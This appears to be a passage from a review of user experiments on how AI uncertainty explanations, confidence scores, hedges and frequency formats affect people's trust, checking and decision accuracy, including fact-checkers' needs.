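The score had a clearer effect than its explanation. Participants used 63% of predictions with high certainty and 47% of those with low certainty. Explaining the score evidently did not lead people to use it more, since those who read uncertainty explanations named it as a basis for their decision in 27% of cases, compared with 35% in the group with the score alone. One participant found the model "very contradictory and confused" on some claims. Readers may naturally react this way to a text that gives reasons for and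 against the same verdict, especially if they expect an argument for it.

The results on trust are harder to interpret. Warren and colleagues report a correlation of 0.43 between trusting the model and following it across all participants, but negative correlations, between −0.17 and −0.35, within each of the three groups. The groups had similar average levels of trust and followed the model about equally often, so these figures can't all be right, and there may be an error in the signs.

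Nobody tested whether the participants understood the model's uncertainty. A test like the one Antorán and colleagues gave their students could ask readers how the model's certainty would change if one of the passages were missing. Readers who had learned something true about the model should predict this better than readers who had seen only the score.

### Saving work or discouraging checking

In the group shown only the score, 83% of people opened all the evidence, compared with 55% and 57% in the groups shown explanations. The explanations may have saved people work by quoting the relevant parts of the evidence. They may also have discouraged people from checking whether the model had read the evidence correctly.

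The missed checks seem to have done little harm. People with explanations used 32% and 39% of the wrong predictions, and people without them used 36%. Some participants also used the explanations to find mistakes. One wrote, "Sometimes by reading the explanations I could spot errors in the AI's logic."

This depends on which passage people skip. The windmill explanation leaves out the second passage, but that passage supports the model's verdict, so a reader who skipped it lost little. If the verdict had been wrong, the skipped passage might have exposed the error. Researchers could test this by putting the decisive evidence sometimes in a passage the explanation quotes and sometimes in one it leaves out, then comparing how often people follow wrong advice. They should also measure the time people spend on each claim, which was not an outcome in this experiment.

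Checking was also unusually easy, since the evidence was one click away in the same window. All but three of the 208 participants opened at least some of it. In earlier studies that Warren and colleagues cite, only 10% to 28% of people clicked on links to outside sources. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* suggests that easy access may have compensated for weaknesses in both kinds of explanation and hidden a difference between them. In an ordinary chatbot, where checking takes more effort, both the benefit of a good explanation and the harm from a misleading one could be greater.

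The researchers also edited some of the explanations. They added missing references to the selected evidence and the certainty score, made the explanations for each claim equally long, and gave both kinds an almost identical opening sentence. Equal length made the comparison fairer, but the similar format may have made the two kinds harder to tell apart. Unedited explanations would probably have been less helpful. The study used only eight claims, so a few unusually clear or confusing examples could have influenced the results.

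### How much detail to show

Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, tested whether more detailed information about uncertainty makes people check more. They recruited 192 people in the United States, nearly all with a university degree and none with a medical job. The participants answered eight difficult yes/no questions about medicine with the help of answers from GPT-4o mini, half of which were wrong. They could click on links in the answers or search the web. All of them saw the same answers, but each group of 48 saw the uncertainty in a different form:

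- No uncertainty: the answer alone.
- Whole answer: a bar with a single score, which the model had stated itself.
- Reasoning steps: a diagram of the main claim and the arguments for and against it, each with a score based on the model's own statement.
- Single words: red highlighting, which was darker for words to which the model had given a lower probability.

| Uncertainty shown for | Agreed with right answers | Agreed with wrong answers | Confidence in own answer, out of 5 | Correct decisions |
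|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 83% | 52% | 4.25 | 66% |
| Whole answer | 77% | 55% | 4.09 | 62% |
| Reasoning steps | 82% | 52% | 3.96 | 65% |
| Single words | 89% | 57% | 4.16 | 65% |

Highlighting single words made people agree with the model significantly more often, by about 6 percentage points for both right and wrong answers, so accuracy did not improve. Perhaps the highlighting made the other words look more reliable than they were. A low probability can also reflect a choice between synonyms rather than doubt about a fact. Some participants described the red marks as "visual noise".

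Of the three displays, the diagram of reasoning steps is the closest to an uncertainty explanation, because it includes arguments against the answer. It reduced checking, and people who saw it searched the web for 25% of the questions, compared with 34% in the group without uncertainty information. They also clicked on fewer links (32% compared with 56%), but the link figures are less reliable because the paper gives different values in different places and one of its confidence intervals extends to 103%.

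Villavicencio and colleagues warn that people may have treated the diagram as a substitute for independent checking. But their results also fit a more favourable interpretation, that most of the searches people skipped were unnecessary. People with the diagram searched the web for 34% of the questions the model had answered wrongly, which is about how often the group without uncertainty information searched overall, and for only 16% of those it had answered correctly.

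Searching less also did not noticeably reduce accuracy, perhaps because searching helped so little. One participant reported checking carefully and being very confident, yet got only half of the answers right. A quick search would settle more questions if people were checking a train time or a quotation, so skipping it could reduce accuracy more.

The three displays differed in how their scores were produced as well as in their level of detail, and only the diagram contained extra arguments. Those arguments could have reduced checking even without scores. A group that saw the diagram without scores would show how much of the effect came from the uncertainty information. The researchers also did not correct the model's scores for overconfidence, and some participants noticed that high certainty did not always mean a good answer. More accurate scores might have led to better decisions.

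### Hedges and the value of caution

Earlier research on readers mostly concerned hedges and numbers. In *I'm Not Sure, But*, Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) gave 404 people medical questions to answer. Some got no AI help, but most saw answers from a fictional AI search engine. Of those who saw AI answers, one group saw no hedges. For the other two groups, half of the answers contained a hedge, either in the first person ("I'm not sure, but...") or in an impersonal form ("There is uncertainty, but...").

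People who saw first-person hedges were less confident in the system, agreed with it less often and gave more correct answers than people who saw no hedges. According to a further analysis, they gave more correct answers because they relied less on wrong ones. The effects of impersonal hedges were weaker and not statistically significant. This does not prove that first-person hedges work better, because one of two similar effects can be significant when the other is not.

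The hedges appeared at random, so they gave no information about which answers were wrong. They could help only by making people more cautious in general, which was useful because the system answered half of the yes/no questions wrongly. Suppose someone's own research leads to the right answer 65% of the time. Researching ten questions instead of accepting the system's answers would then gain 1.5 correct answers on average if the system is right 50% of the time, but lose 3 if it is right 95% of the time. The more accurate a model is, the more its hedges need to identify which answers are likely to be wrong.

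Later work has confirmed that expressions of doubt make people more sceptical, but has not shown that they reliably improve decisions. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) describes research in which hedges lowered people's confidence and acceptance without improving accuracy. It also describes an experiment in which showing the AI's confidence did not help, because people struggled with the same cases as the AI and could do little with a warning that a case was difficult.

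*When Should I Trust This?* (Warren, Eser and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest recent experiment, with 5,151 AI users in the United States. Each saw a screenshot of one chatbot answer about gardening, mathematics or medicine. The researchers varied whether the answer was right and whether it came with a confidence label, a percentage, sources, sources with a short comment, or none of these.

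People shown high confidence rated the answer's accuracy at 3.77 out of 5 on average, and those shown low confidence rated it at 3.62. Right and wrong answers also averaged 3.77 and 3.62, so an arbitrary sign of confidence influenced people's judgement about as much as whether the answer was right. Once people learned whether it was right, the type of indicator no longer had a detectable effect on their trust in the chatbot.

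The short comments came closest to explaining the uncertainty. For example, low-confidence gardening advice carried the comment "Not many sources list these same instructions". People who saw sources with a comment gave the highest average rating for having enough information to judge the answer, at 3.50 out of 5, only slightly above the 3.34 for a confidence label in a speech bubble. The study did not measure whether the information helped them decide correctly.

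### Longer answers

Adding an explanation also makes an answer longer, which can influence readers by itself. Steyvers and colleagues (2025), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, found that longer explanations raised people's confidence in a model's answers even when the extra length did not improve accuracy. A study of uncertainty explanations therefore needs a comparison text of similar length. In the experiment with 208 people, the verdict explanations provided one, but the single sentence shown to the score-only group did not, so part of the explanations' advantage in helpfulness could have come from their length.

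In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), participants answered difficult questions alone, again after seeing an AI's answer, and once more after seeing an explanation. Their accuracy was 37.0% alone, 49.8% with the AI's answer, and 48.8% with the explanation. Their confidence rose during the experiment, but the explanations did not improve their decisions.

The researchers had told the participants that the AI was right about 76% of the time. Participants would probably have done much better by following it on every question than by deciding case by case, so the explanations also failed to persuade them to accept good advice. The reported test statistics imply that there were only about 27 participants. The experiment did not vary the length of the explanations, so it does not directly confirm the finding of Steyvers and colleagues, but it supports the more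 general point that confidence and accuracy can change separately.

### Percentages and frequencies

*Communicating Uncertainty in Explanations of the Outcomes of Machine Learning Models* (Zukerman and Maruf, 2024) compares two ways of expressing a model's confidence in a prediction of heart disease. One was a plain percentage, such as "90% confident". The other added a frequency, such as the model having been right for 180 of 200 residents with the same age group, blood pressure and blood fats.

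The analysis covered responses from 86 people, of whom 29 saw only percentages, 28 only frequencies and 29 both. People who saw only one format rated it about the same whether it was percentages or frequencies. Those who saw both strongly preferred frequencies. When asked which format would help them make a better decision, this group chose the frequency in 90 of 116 cases and the plain percentage in 10.

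Besides using a different kind of number, the frequency format includes the percentage, shows where it comes from and is several times as long. The people who compared the formats also always saw the plain percentage first. They may therefore have preferred the frequency format for its explanation of the number, or for its length, more than for the frequencies themselves.

The extra information can still be valuable. If a model was right about 18 of 20 similar people, the 90% has a standard error of about 7 percentage points, compared with about 2 points if it was right about 180 of 200. People who saw only frequencies were more willing to accept predictions based on 200 people than those based on 20. Unlike a percentage alone, a frequency can thus give people a reason for doubt by showing that the model has seen few similar cases.

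But in both formats, the size of the percentage was the main influence on people. Among people who saw only one format, 90% confidence raised their willingness to accept a prediction by 0.5 points on a seven-point scale, and 65% confidence lowered it by about 0.25. Zukerman and Maruf did not test whether frequencies led to more correct decisions.

The experiment with 5,151 people compared percentages with labels but did not include frequencies, so it does not settle whether people prefer frequencies. It does show that people's preferences are a poor guide to how a format affects them. Most of the eight people whom Warren, Eser and colleagues interviewed beforehand preferred percentages to labels such as "high confidence" because percentages seemed more exact. But in the experiment, people who saw percentages initially trusted the chatbot least, and those who saw labels trusted it most. Lower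 trust is not necessarily worse, since half of the answers were wrong.

The people interviewed also interpreted the same percentage in different ways. Some took it as the chance that the answer was right, others as the share of the answer that was accurate or that came from the source. One person thought high confidence meant the chatbot had already checked its answer. Someone who believes this may skip a check that the percentage was meant to encourage. A short, correct definition next to the number would help.

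### What professional fact-checkers ask for

Warren, Shklovski and Augenstein (2025) studied the needs of professional fact-checkers in *Show Me the Work*. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* summarises these needs. Fact-checkers need more than a final label, and want explanations that trace the evidence, point out missing information and clarify what is uncertain. They also need to judge how reliable each source is and reconcile conflicting evidence.

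CLUE meets only some of these needs, partly because it does not assess the sources of the passages it quotes. In the example of the quotation attributed to both Churchill and the Reverend Cole, one passage might come from a newspaper of Cole's time and the other from an undated collection of quotations. That difference could matter more to a fact-checker than the conflict between the passages.

The experiment with 208 people left out the sources' names so that participants' opinions of particular publishers would not affect the results. The instructions described all the evidence as reasonably reliable. Many participants still wanted to know where it came from, and some tried to work it out from the language and layout. Participants also tended to find passages with statistics more credible, even without knowing who had produced the numbers. An explanation that quotes an impressive figure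 without its source could seem more credible for the same reason.

Professionals and casual readers also need different things from an explanation. Fact-checkers normally inspect the evidence before publishing, so an explanation is useful if it leads them to the decisive document sooner. Casual readers may read nothing else, so it matters more that the explanation makes clear when they need to check. Most participants in these experiments were members of the public, so the results may not apply to fact-checkers. Explanations can mislead experts too. In the small egRUE study, medical experts sometimes became more confident in a wrong prediction after seeing what made the model uncertain. A test with fact-checkers should therefore measure both the speed and the accuracy of their verdicts.
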